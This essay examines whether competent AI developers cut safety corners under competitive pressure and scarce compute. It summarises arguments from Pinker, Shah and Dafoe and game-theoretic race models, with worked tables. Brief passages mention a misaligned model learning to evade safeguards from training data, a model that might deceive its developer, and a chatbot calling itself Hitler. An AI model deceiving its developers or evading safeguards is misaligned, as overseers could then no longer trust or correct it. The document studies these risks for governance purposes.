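# Whether competent organisations cut corners on AI safety under pressure

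## The claim and how it could be tested

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, limit what users can do with them and study how to make them behave as intended. This safety work takes time, money and computing power that could otherwise go into making models more capable. Every frontier developer (a company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability) has to decide how much safety work to do.

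Some people hold that an organisation competent enough to build a powerful AI system would not relax its safety measures to save a few months or some computing power. Others think that competition and scarcity push even capable and well-meaning developers to relax them. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, took the second view, arguing that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners" to finish sooner.

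Defenders of the optimistic claim give quite different reasons for it, and an objection that defeats one of them can leave the rest standing.

### Clever people would test the system first

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls stories of AI catastrophe self-refuting because they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it "control of the universe without testing how it works". He adds that rich societies have become obsessed with safety, and that their rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since the first half of the twentieth century. He sees no reason why engineers would abandon that concern when they switch on an AI. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*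 (2019), he accuses those who fear AI of imagining a technology without its obvious safeguards, then announcing that it needs them.

The history supports a weaker conclusion than Pinker draws from it. By his own account, deaths fell because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and new designs. Whole societies learned over decades, after a great many accidents and with regulators at work, so their experience is little evidence of how one company would act in the weeks before a launch. Testing also comes in degrees. Pinker makes it hard to believe that a developer would release a powerful system with no tests at all, but his argument does not apply to a developer that tests for four days when it thinks four weeks are necessary.

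### A disaster would hit the developer too

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave a more careful argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He estimated very roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even if the people then worried about long-term risks did nothing more. One of his reasons was that extinction would be as bad for the institutions building AI as for everyone else. When the interviewers asked whether competition would push developers to continue despite safety failures, he found this "somewhat untrue". He argued that a nuclear threat works because the destruction falls on the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm whoever caused it. He would worry a bit if the United States and China each believed that the first to build advanced AI would win everything,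 but even then he did not expect anyone to race with no thought to safety, because extinction is worse than losing.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) turns the same idea into a set of simple games. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the ordinary arms race, these are the only effects of building. Grace then adds a chance that building the technology destroys everything both players own, whoever builds it. The table, calculated from her rules, shows each player's expected gain or loss. If neither builds, both get zero.

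| Chance that building destroys everything | Build while the rival holds back | Build while the rival builds | Hold back while the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. With no risk of destruction, the only equilibrium is that both build, although both would be better off if neither did. With certain destruction, the only equilibrium is that both hold back. At 50 percent risk there are two equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, the number of equilibria changes at 45 and 90 percent. Grace invented the numbers and warns that human extinction is much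 more than ten times as bad as paying for a research programme, so the thresholds don't apply to real AI. The model still shows that whether danger to oneself prevents a race depends on how large the danger is.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates because other cities are doing it. Developers may race even when racing does not serve them. The comparison is a good reason to doubt developers who say they have no choice, but it gives no reason to rely on self-interest to keep them careful. Whether a developer builds depends on how large it thinks the risk is. One that believes the risk is 5 percent will build, even if the true figure is 95 percent, and Grace allows that people might build ruinous machines by mistake.

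Most possible disasters also fall well short of extinction, and in those the developer bears only part of the harm. The rest is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decided to run the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. The victim bears the harm, so the company has less reason to spend money on preventing it. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued, much as Shah does, that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because the public and regulators would turn on them. That is plausible for an established company that expects a long future. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI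 start-ups fighting to survive take even less care over rare catastrophes. A company that may be bankrupt next year gains little from removing a small chance of being ruined five years from now.

Rivals further reduce the benefit a developer gets from its own caution. Economists describe a continuing danger by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose two developers each add one percentage point a year to the hazard rate of a disaster that would ruin both. If one of them halves its own contribution, at great expense, it still faces a hazard rate of 1.5 percent a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is one of several recent economics papers that model a danger competitors share in this way.

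### Reckless companies would fall behind

A different defence relies on selection rather than prudence. Building a frontier model takes many careful decisions, and an organisation that is careless about danger is probably careless about its data, code and staff as well. Its products fail, customers leave, and better-run rivals overtake it. By the time AI becomes truly dangerous, reckless organisations would no longer be able to build it.

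Markets sometimes work this way. According to a summary by Austin ML Journal Club (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite aviation and self-driving cars, where people can trace a harm to the product's maker and the law holds the maker liable. They give social media as the opposite case.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the building of superintelligent AI, rejects the idea that reckless companies tend to be incompetent. Its page *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete by bringing a high-performance product to market sooner and cheaper. It cites Volkswagen and Boeing, which both cut corners and remain giants of their industries. It also cites a July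 2025 news story that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won a US Department of Defense contract while a version of its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

These cases disprove the idea that competition reliably removes careless companies. They don't show how often competition fails to remove them, because MIRI chose companies that survived, and a fair count would also include those that carelessness ruined. The count matters little to MIRI, which believes that no team could build a superintelligence safely with anything like present methods.

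### What the word "competent" hides

Skill at engineering and care about danger evidently do not always go together. To avoid a disaster, a developer has to see the danger, be able to reduce it, be willing to make the sacrifices this requires, and be free to make them when its rivals do not. In everyday speech, people call a company "competent" without distinguishing between these conditions. It is clearer to use "competence" only for foresight and ability, and to treat the willingness and freedom to make sacrifices separately.

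Outsiders may mistake the limits of what a competent organisation can do for indifference to safety. Shah, who now heads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in December 2025 that a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with several others. The company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, although many are available.

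Pinker's argument is about foresight and ability, and Shah's 2019 argument is about willingness. Neither shows that a developer is free to slow down for the sake of safety. UChicago News reports on a mathematical model of competing AI firms in which competition can drive all of them toward speed, even though each may prefer a slower and safer race. A company may therefore see the danger and still be pushed to move faster.

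### Safety that sells and safety that does not

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was later Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, argued in *AI governance* (2020) that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. A reader objected that people happily pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and that manufacturers advertise their products' safety. Dafoe agreed that competition rewards safety when it helps a competitor win. He had meant the safety measures that don't improve a product's performance and so earn nothing in the market.

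A bank that licenses a language model will pay for one that does not leak account details or insult customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows in a formal model that a provider can charge more for a safer language model, because client firms bear costs when it misbehaves, and that competition among the clients generally raises the provider's spending on safety. The formal model assumes that all client firms are alike, which real ones are not, but the mechanism is plausible. The bank has little reason, however, to pay for a test of whether the same language model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the people the test protects are not customers of the bank or the developer. Fines and audits can make such a test worth the developer's money, but without them it belongs to Dafoe's remainder.

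Dafoe and his critic also differed over the cause. The critic blamed only externalities, arguing that competition would do no harm if an unsafe AI endangered only its developer and the developer's customers. Dafoe replied that a contestant can rationally accept more danger to itself in order to keep up. He compared the situation to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, and the bidders use up resources competing for the prize. The pressure is greatest when competitors are closely matched, because a little more effort is then most likely to change who wins. It is weak for a developer so far ahead or behind that more effort makes no difference. If Dafoe is right, competition can push a developer to take more risk even when the developer would suffer all of the harm from a disaster.

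### When a saving counts as a cut corner

A developer cuts a corner when it does less for safety than it promised, or less than it judges the risk to require, to save time, money or other resources. Many of these promises appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A developer's judgement of the risk is harder to observe. Some of it appears in system cards, the reports developers publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some appears only in internal messages or in what employees later say.

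Another yardstick is what the same developer would do if it had no rivals. Falling short of it suggests that the cause is competition, rather than laziness or a tight budget. Nobody can observe the developer without its rivals, so researchers study this comparison using mathematical models and experiments in which they control the competition.

The yardsticks can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people in his field liked the idea of including AI safety research in a model's training data, so that the model could later help with such research. Many now prefer to filter it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. If a company had promised to include this research, dropping the promise today would fail the yardstick of promises but pass the yardstick of judgement, and the company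 would have the same reason to drop it even if it had no rivals. Conversely, a company could promise very little, keep its word and still do less than it privately thinks prudent. Shah, who works for Google, prefers its cautious wording to other companies' bolder commitments because he finds it easier to trust. But judging developers on promises alone would give them a reason to make none.

A developer that skips a useless test is not cutting a corner. Shah argues that many tests for dangerous capabilities need not be repeated just before each launch, because capabilities grow fairly smoothly. A developer can set its alarm threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, he says, and rely on results from a month ago or from the previous model. But small changes late in training can considerably alter a model's inclination to behave badly, so he wants fresh tests of that inclination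 before release if the case for safety rests on them. The distinction is sensible, but the people who decide that a test is useless are often the people who save time by skipping it, and Shah himself says that companies keep launch schedules as short as they can. A developer's reason for skipping a test therefore deserves more trust if the developer wrote it down before the deadline was in sight.

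### What each side predicts

If the optimistic claim is right, safety effort should depend on the level of danger and hold steady when a rival gets close or when money, staff or computing power run short. If the claim is wrong, effort should fall at those times even though the danger has not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a similar question with human players, examining whether they respond to the level of risk, their own risk preferences or their position in the race.

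Dafoe's distinction makes the prediction more precise. A developer under pressure may spend more on safety in total, because customers want a reliable product, while cutting back on the tests and safeguards that benefit only third parties. Total spending would then be misleading, so researchers should measure the safety work that customers don't pay for. If the argument from selection is right, careless developers should drop out of the leading group before their systems become dangerous.

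Shah said in 2019 that historical case studies of how people had handled earlier technologies could change his mind about whether AI researchers would deal with problems as they arose, as could studies of how AI researchers actually think and behave.

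## Models of competition between developers

A race model is a mathematical model in which developers gain from being first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. Most assume that every developer is rational, meaning that it knows the odds of disaster, works out the consequences of each choice and makes no mistakes. If such developers still take too little care, incompetence cannot be the reason. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019, without a formal model, that competition could produce a race to the bottom on AI safety. With formal models, researchers can work out exactly what conditions such a race requires.

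### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

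Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins at e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster at e = 1. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, since it would win anyway.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the stronger one lead by Δ. Suppose the leader plans to use safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It is content to stay behind as long as

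s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.8, the follower would overtake, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower and staying behind only 0.48. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. Half of these races end in disaster. With enmity of 1, the follower gets no benefit from the leader's success and will accept any risk to prevent it. The leader then has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

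Both teams would be better off with an enforceable agreement. At enmity 0.4, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower, while complete safety on both sides would give them 1 and 0.6. Both teams understand the danger perfectly, and a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. So the prospect of a shared disaster does not always keep competitors careful. It does when the leader is far enough ahead. In this example, a leader with a lead of 0.4 or more takes no risk. That fits Dafoe's view that pressure is greatest between closely matched competitors.

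Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know and how many of them compete. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. A team can then gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, while random differences in capability can put it up to two points ahead.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
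|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is level with a rival has reason to think that a small cut in safety will change who wins, but a team that cannot tell has no particular reason to think so. More knowledge does not always increase the danger, however. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. If teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can also reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

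The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces a developer's speed by one unit. This is an extreme version of what AI researchers call a safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system safe. If precautions slow developers only a little compared with the differences in their capability, the danger in the model becomes small.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

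In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, winning never leaves a developer worse off than a disaster would. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

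This can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a firm gains 60 by building AGI first, loses 100 in a disaster, and there is a 40 percent chance of disaster whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4 on average. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave it with 0. But if a rival wins, the firm gets no prize and faces the same chance of disaster, which is worth −40 on average. Since its rivals are going to build AGI, it would much rather win than lose. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes one of them, Dziuda, as saying that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

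In this example, the expected loss of 40 appears on both sides of the firm's comparison, so it does not affect the firm's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the race to AGI on the same kind of cancellation. Because all players share the catastrophe, its size does not affect when they deploy. The loss cancels exactly only if the risk is the same whoever wins. A firm whose system was riskier than its rival's would have some reason to hold back, but perhaps not much. With the numbers above, it would still prefer winning at any risk up to 62.5 percent.

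Shah argued that extinction is worse than losing the race, which is surely right, but a developer rarely gets to choose between the two. It usually has to choose between joining a risky race that it might win and staying out while others run that race anyway.

### Fear of ruin and love of victory

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) examines whether developers are careful when they fear a disaster far more than they want to win. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if the loosest version any player chooses passes an unknown threshold, it causes a disaster for every player. A disaster lowers a player's payoff by 1, losing the competition leaves it unchanged, and winning raises it by the value of a prize. If the prize is worth 0.1, a disaster matters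 ten times as much to the player as victory.

The outcome depends heavily on how decisive a small advantage is, which Polborn represents with an exponent, α. When two players compete, one whose restrictions are one percent looser than its rival's wins about 51 percent of the time if α is 3 and 57 percent if α is 30. In one of Polborn's examples, the probability of disaster rises in proportion to looseness. With a prize of 0.1, his formula gives a 7 percent chance of disaster when α is 3 and a 42 percent chance when α is 30. Each player expects to lose about 0.39 when α is 30, but would expect to gain almost 0.05 if both kept the danger close to zero.

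These are the safest equilibria. There is always another, in which every player drops all restrictions. If one player alone kept its restrictions, it would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the danger depends only on the least restricted player. Polborn mentions an argument that players in such games tend to find the best equilibrium, but in his examples even the best one can be bad.

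In Polborn's model, players may differ in how much they want to win, but they all end up equally lax, at a level set by the player that wants to win most. A cautious majority of developers would therefore achieve very little if one developer were reckless. Something similar probably applies to beliefs, which the model does not vary, because a developer that underestimates the danger would behave much like one that is very keen to win.

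In the most extreme result, players drop all restrictions once a small advantage is decisive enough. This assumes that loosening restrictions is free, and Polborn accepts that the result might not hold if each further step cost real money. Building a frontier model is expensive, but leaving out a test or a safeguard usually saves money.

### The contest and the externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the effects of competitive pressure in months and percentages. In its model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. They race through a takeoff period that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that reaches a given capability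 later is usually better prepared for it. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

Gan compares companies that choose their own pace with companies under a common rule, which sets the single research share that maximises their combined payoff.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
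| Three companies choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much safety a company demands in return for one more month of delay. He measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the takeoff period. Under the common rule, delay only postpones profits, which reduces their value by 0.25 percent a month. Another month of delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by more than this.

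A company that chooses for itself bears the full loss from its delay but counts only a third of the hazard it removes, since the other two thirds would have fallen on its rivals. This externality triples the hazard reduction the company needs to justify delaying, to 0.75 percent a month. The company also worries about losing the prize. In the model, a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5, and this contest adds another 7.5 percent a month to that requirement. The total is 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

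In Gan's model, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the externality can be removed. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight it gives to every advantage of speed.

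These inputs are all assumed rather than measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan imposed the 50 percent research share, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing companies would choose it. The contest's contribution is therefore large mostly because Gan assumed a fast race. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest explains only 44 percent of the gap on average. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, makes companies choose the assumed pace.

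The model also holds safety research at 5 percent of computing power, so companies cut corners by leaving less time for it. Gan tries requiring all of them to devote 25 percent to safety. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using computing power that had served customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. He concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that audits safety but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race. The model exaggerates how strongly companies would respond, because its customers bring in no income and companies lose nothing by diverting computing power from them. A real company would find it harder to speed up this way.

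### The number of developers

In two models, adding competitors generally increases the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

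Polborn found the opposite, that more players make disaster less likely, a year before he co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In his 2025 example with α at 30, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. The risk is highest with two players because each can take the prize from the other with a small step. When there are more players, the same step is less likely to win the prize, but a disaster would be just as bad for the player who takes it.

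The models give different results because they represent the danger differently. In Polborn's model, the danger to everyone depends only on the most careless player. In Gan's main case, a fixed total danger is divided equally among the companies, so each company takes less of it into account when another joins. In another version, each company contributes its own fixed amount of danger. The pressure on each company then stops growing once there are three, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculates because more companies are running the risk.

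Merging developers would therefore reduce risk in some of these scenarios and increase it in others. If accidents can happen independently at every developer, having fewer developers is probably safer. If the danger comes from whichever developer pushes furthest, reducing ten rivals to two evenly matched ones could be the worst option.

### When two firms can hold back together

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, and Gan's companies pick one research share for the whole period. Actual developers watch one another for years and can change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do the same. At every moment each firm chooses its speed, from standing still to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. There is no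 danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, but while it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

Pacing means advancing capability more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. In this model, it means advancing at exactly the threshold speed. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, their profits grow at a fraction g of that rate, or g(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth but exposes the firms to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate above the threshold is constant, both firms do better by pacing together when it exceeds this extra growth. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.06, the extra growth is 3 percent a year.

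Both firms can know this and still race, since each controls only its own speed. If a firm falls back to the threshold while its rival never slows, it soon loses its lead, and the rival then exposes both to the hazard. A leading firm would therefore slow down only if avoiding the hazard for a while is worth more than the growth it gives up. That growth is (1 − g)α, which is more than the (1 − g)(α − β) it would give up if the rival slowed too. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.04, the leader would slow down only if the hazard rate is above 5 percent a year.

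This produces three regions:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | Racing only |
| From 3% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, as in Grace's game at 50 percent risk. The firms can sustain pacing through the threat that both will race forever once either departs from the threshold. But if they start out racing, neither can end the race by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the limits from 3 and 5 percent to 1.2 and 2 percent.

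The optimists are thus partly right, because self-interested firms can restrain themselves without a government when the danger is great enough. But this pacing equilibrium is easier to maintain than to reach, which matters for the present situation. Where capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, firms may prefer to keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take so long and leave them exposed for so much of that time.

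The second agreement also requires that firms notice when a rival breaks it. Developers have internal models that the public has not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a new capability becomes visible. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before the other responds. In the example with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the agreement can survive a lag of up to nine years when the hazard rate is 4 percent. At 3.2 percent, just inside the middle region, a lag of a year and a half is too long. If growth, discounting and danger were all ten times as fast, the limits would be ten times shorter, and a lag of about eight weeks would be too long in the second case.

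The model probably makes secrecy look better than it is, because it assumes that a system causes no danger until its developer deploys it. If a system could do harm inside the company during the lag, the agreement would be less valuable to begin with.

### Trust and late news

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a starker decision, in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. It cites two remarks from January 2026 as motivation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. In the model, when the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm likewise wants to stop if the other does.

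If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. The firms go no further than a firm would if it always mistakenly believed that its rival was about to stop. That point is never earlier than where a single firm without competitors would stop, and it can be well past it. So even with perfect information, competition can make firms take risks that neither would take alone.

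Delays in learning that a rival has stopped do more harm. If news travels slowly enough, a firm that stops may be exposed for a long time to a rival that has not yet heard. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain. If news travels faster, the firms do eventually stop, but each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop racing. If the firms have little trust that their rival is sensible, every equilibrium leads to disaster, even when both are sensible. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. In this model, firms can cause a disaster by misjudging each other, even if they judge the technology correctly.

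More transparency does not always help. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news means that a developer loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Early stopping returns only when the news becomes faster still.

Armstrong and colleagues thought information dangerous because a developer that learns its rival is equally strong is tempted to take a risk. Fudenberg and Koh consider a different kind of information and mostly think it useful, because a developer that learns its rival has slowed down has a reason to do the same. Gan considers a third kind, research findings. In his model, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. He admits that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that their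 findings also reach foreign competitors. An outside inspector who confirmed that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how good its models were, would come closest to providing only the useful information.

### Whether one firm's restraint slows the others

According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. A conscientious developer would then have more influence than it would in a simple race.

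Gan is less hopeful. When only one of the three companies in his model slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds all three. A promise by all three to keep to that pace would not hold without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding up again.

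In his model, whether rivals slow down when one company holds back depends on the size of the prize compared with what every surviving company keeps. The rivals' chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a disaster and become more careful. But with three or more companies, each rival also moves closer to an even contest, where a little extra speed is most likely to change the result. The first effect is stronger if the prize is large, and the second is stronger if it is small.

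Gan derives the exact condition under which a small act of restraint by one company slows its rivals in a nearly even race. With N companies, the prize must be more than N(N − 2) times the value that each survivor keeps. That multiple is zero for two companies, so a rival always slows. It is 3 for three companies, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan's example has three companies and a prize of exactly 3 times that value, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others, and only a large one slows them.

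The two papers therefore disagree more about the strength of the effect than about its direction. The case for setting an example is strongest when there are only two serious competitors or when the winner takes nearly everything. Restraint also has to be credible, because a rival that expects the cautious developer to resume racing soon has little reason to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rival committed to racing does not slow down at all.

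### What models can and cannot show

Contrary to one version of the optimistic claim, the models show that competence alone does not guarantee care. Developers that foresee a disaster perfectly and suffer from it themselves can still choose too much risk. This follows from the payoffs and does not depend on observing any company. The models also show the effect of rivals, since a team working alone takes no risks in Armstrong's model and a single developer is more careful than competing developers in Polborn's.

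These models cannot show that real developers face the payoffs they assume. Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, and Gan all assume that developers must give up speed or strength to be safer, and none of them includes customers who pay for a safer product. Their results therefore apply only to the remainder Dafoe describes, the safety that earns developers nothing in the market.

The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker with one aim. They leave out engineers who refuse to sign off a launch, founders who care about people outside the company, and managers who hide bad news from the board. The first two would make a company safer than the models predict, and the third would make it more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took even part of society's losses into account.

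The models also cannot show how large the effect is. The same basic assumptions can give a 7 percent or a 42 percent chance of disaster, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured for AI. Applying any of the models would require knowing how decisive a lead of a few months is, how much a losing developer keeps, how quickly developers can detect what their rivals are doing, and how much danger each developer adds. The last is the hardest to know, since the developers themselves disagree about it.

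Some predictions can still be tested. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, a leader takes less care as the gap to its nearest rival shrinks, even though the technology is no safer. Experimenters can create such a gap between volunteers in a laboratory and record what they do.

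## Scarce compute, money and time

Even a developer with no rival close behind has a limited number of chips. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train more capable models or run safety experiments, but each can do only one of these at a time. The opportunity cost of a safety experiment is the revenue or research progress that the chips could have produced in their best alternative use, which may be worth much more than the cost of running them.

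Buying more chips does not necessarily end the shortage, because capability researchers can usually find a use for extra computing power. Each chip they give up for safety work also becomes more valuable as AI does, so a rich developer can feel as short of chips as a poor one.

### Whether cheaper chips make AI safer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning a prize, while a disaster harms every developer. A developer's level of safety is its odds of not causing a disaster, so a level of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

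Three numbers matter most. α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to secure as it becomes more capable: when performance rises by 1 percent, safety falls by about θ percent. If the developers are identical, dearer computing power makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

θ > α/β.

If α and β are both 0.5, four times the computing power doubles either safety or performance. If the price of computing power then falls and two developers each buy four times as much as before, divided in the same proportions, the extra safety work doubles each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster. But performance doubles too, which divides those odds by 2 to the power of θ. The table shows the result if both developers start at 9 to 1.

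| Case | Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster | Chance that neither causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| After, if θ = 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 86% |
| After, if θ = 1 | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| After, if θ = 1.5 | 6.4 to 1 | 75% |

In practice, the developers would also change how they divide their computing power. Jensen and colleagues find that this does not reverse the direction of the effect, but they checked their results numerically for many values and did not prove them.

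A shortage of chips therefore leads developers to neglect safety only when θ is low. When θ is high, extra chips make systems dangerous faster than they make them safe, so a shortage makes everyone safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low where safety helps sell the product, as with self-driving cars. It is probably higher for dangers that arise only in very capable systems, since a model that cannot write working malware needs no safeguards against doing so.

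There is little evidence on how computing power affects safety. Jensen and colleagues rely on a few tests of early language models, in which harmlessness and helpfulness improved with model size at about the same rate. Those tests are a poor guide to whether a much more capable system would try to deceive its developer.

### Giving one developer more than the others

Cloud companies already supply some AI developers on special terms, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI. Jensen and colleagues find that it can backfire if a government or a wealthy investor does the same for whichever developer seems most careful.

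In their model, a very large subsidy does improve safety. It puts one developer so far ahead that the others can hardly compete, and the leader can then spend its cheap computing power on safety. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model was also careful when its lead was big enough. This assumes that the leader gains nothing from going faster once it is sure to win. A company that wants the profits from advanced AI a year earlier would not slow down so much.

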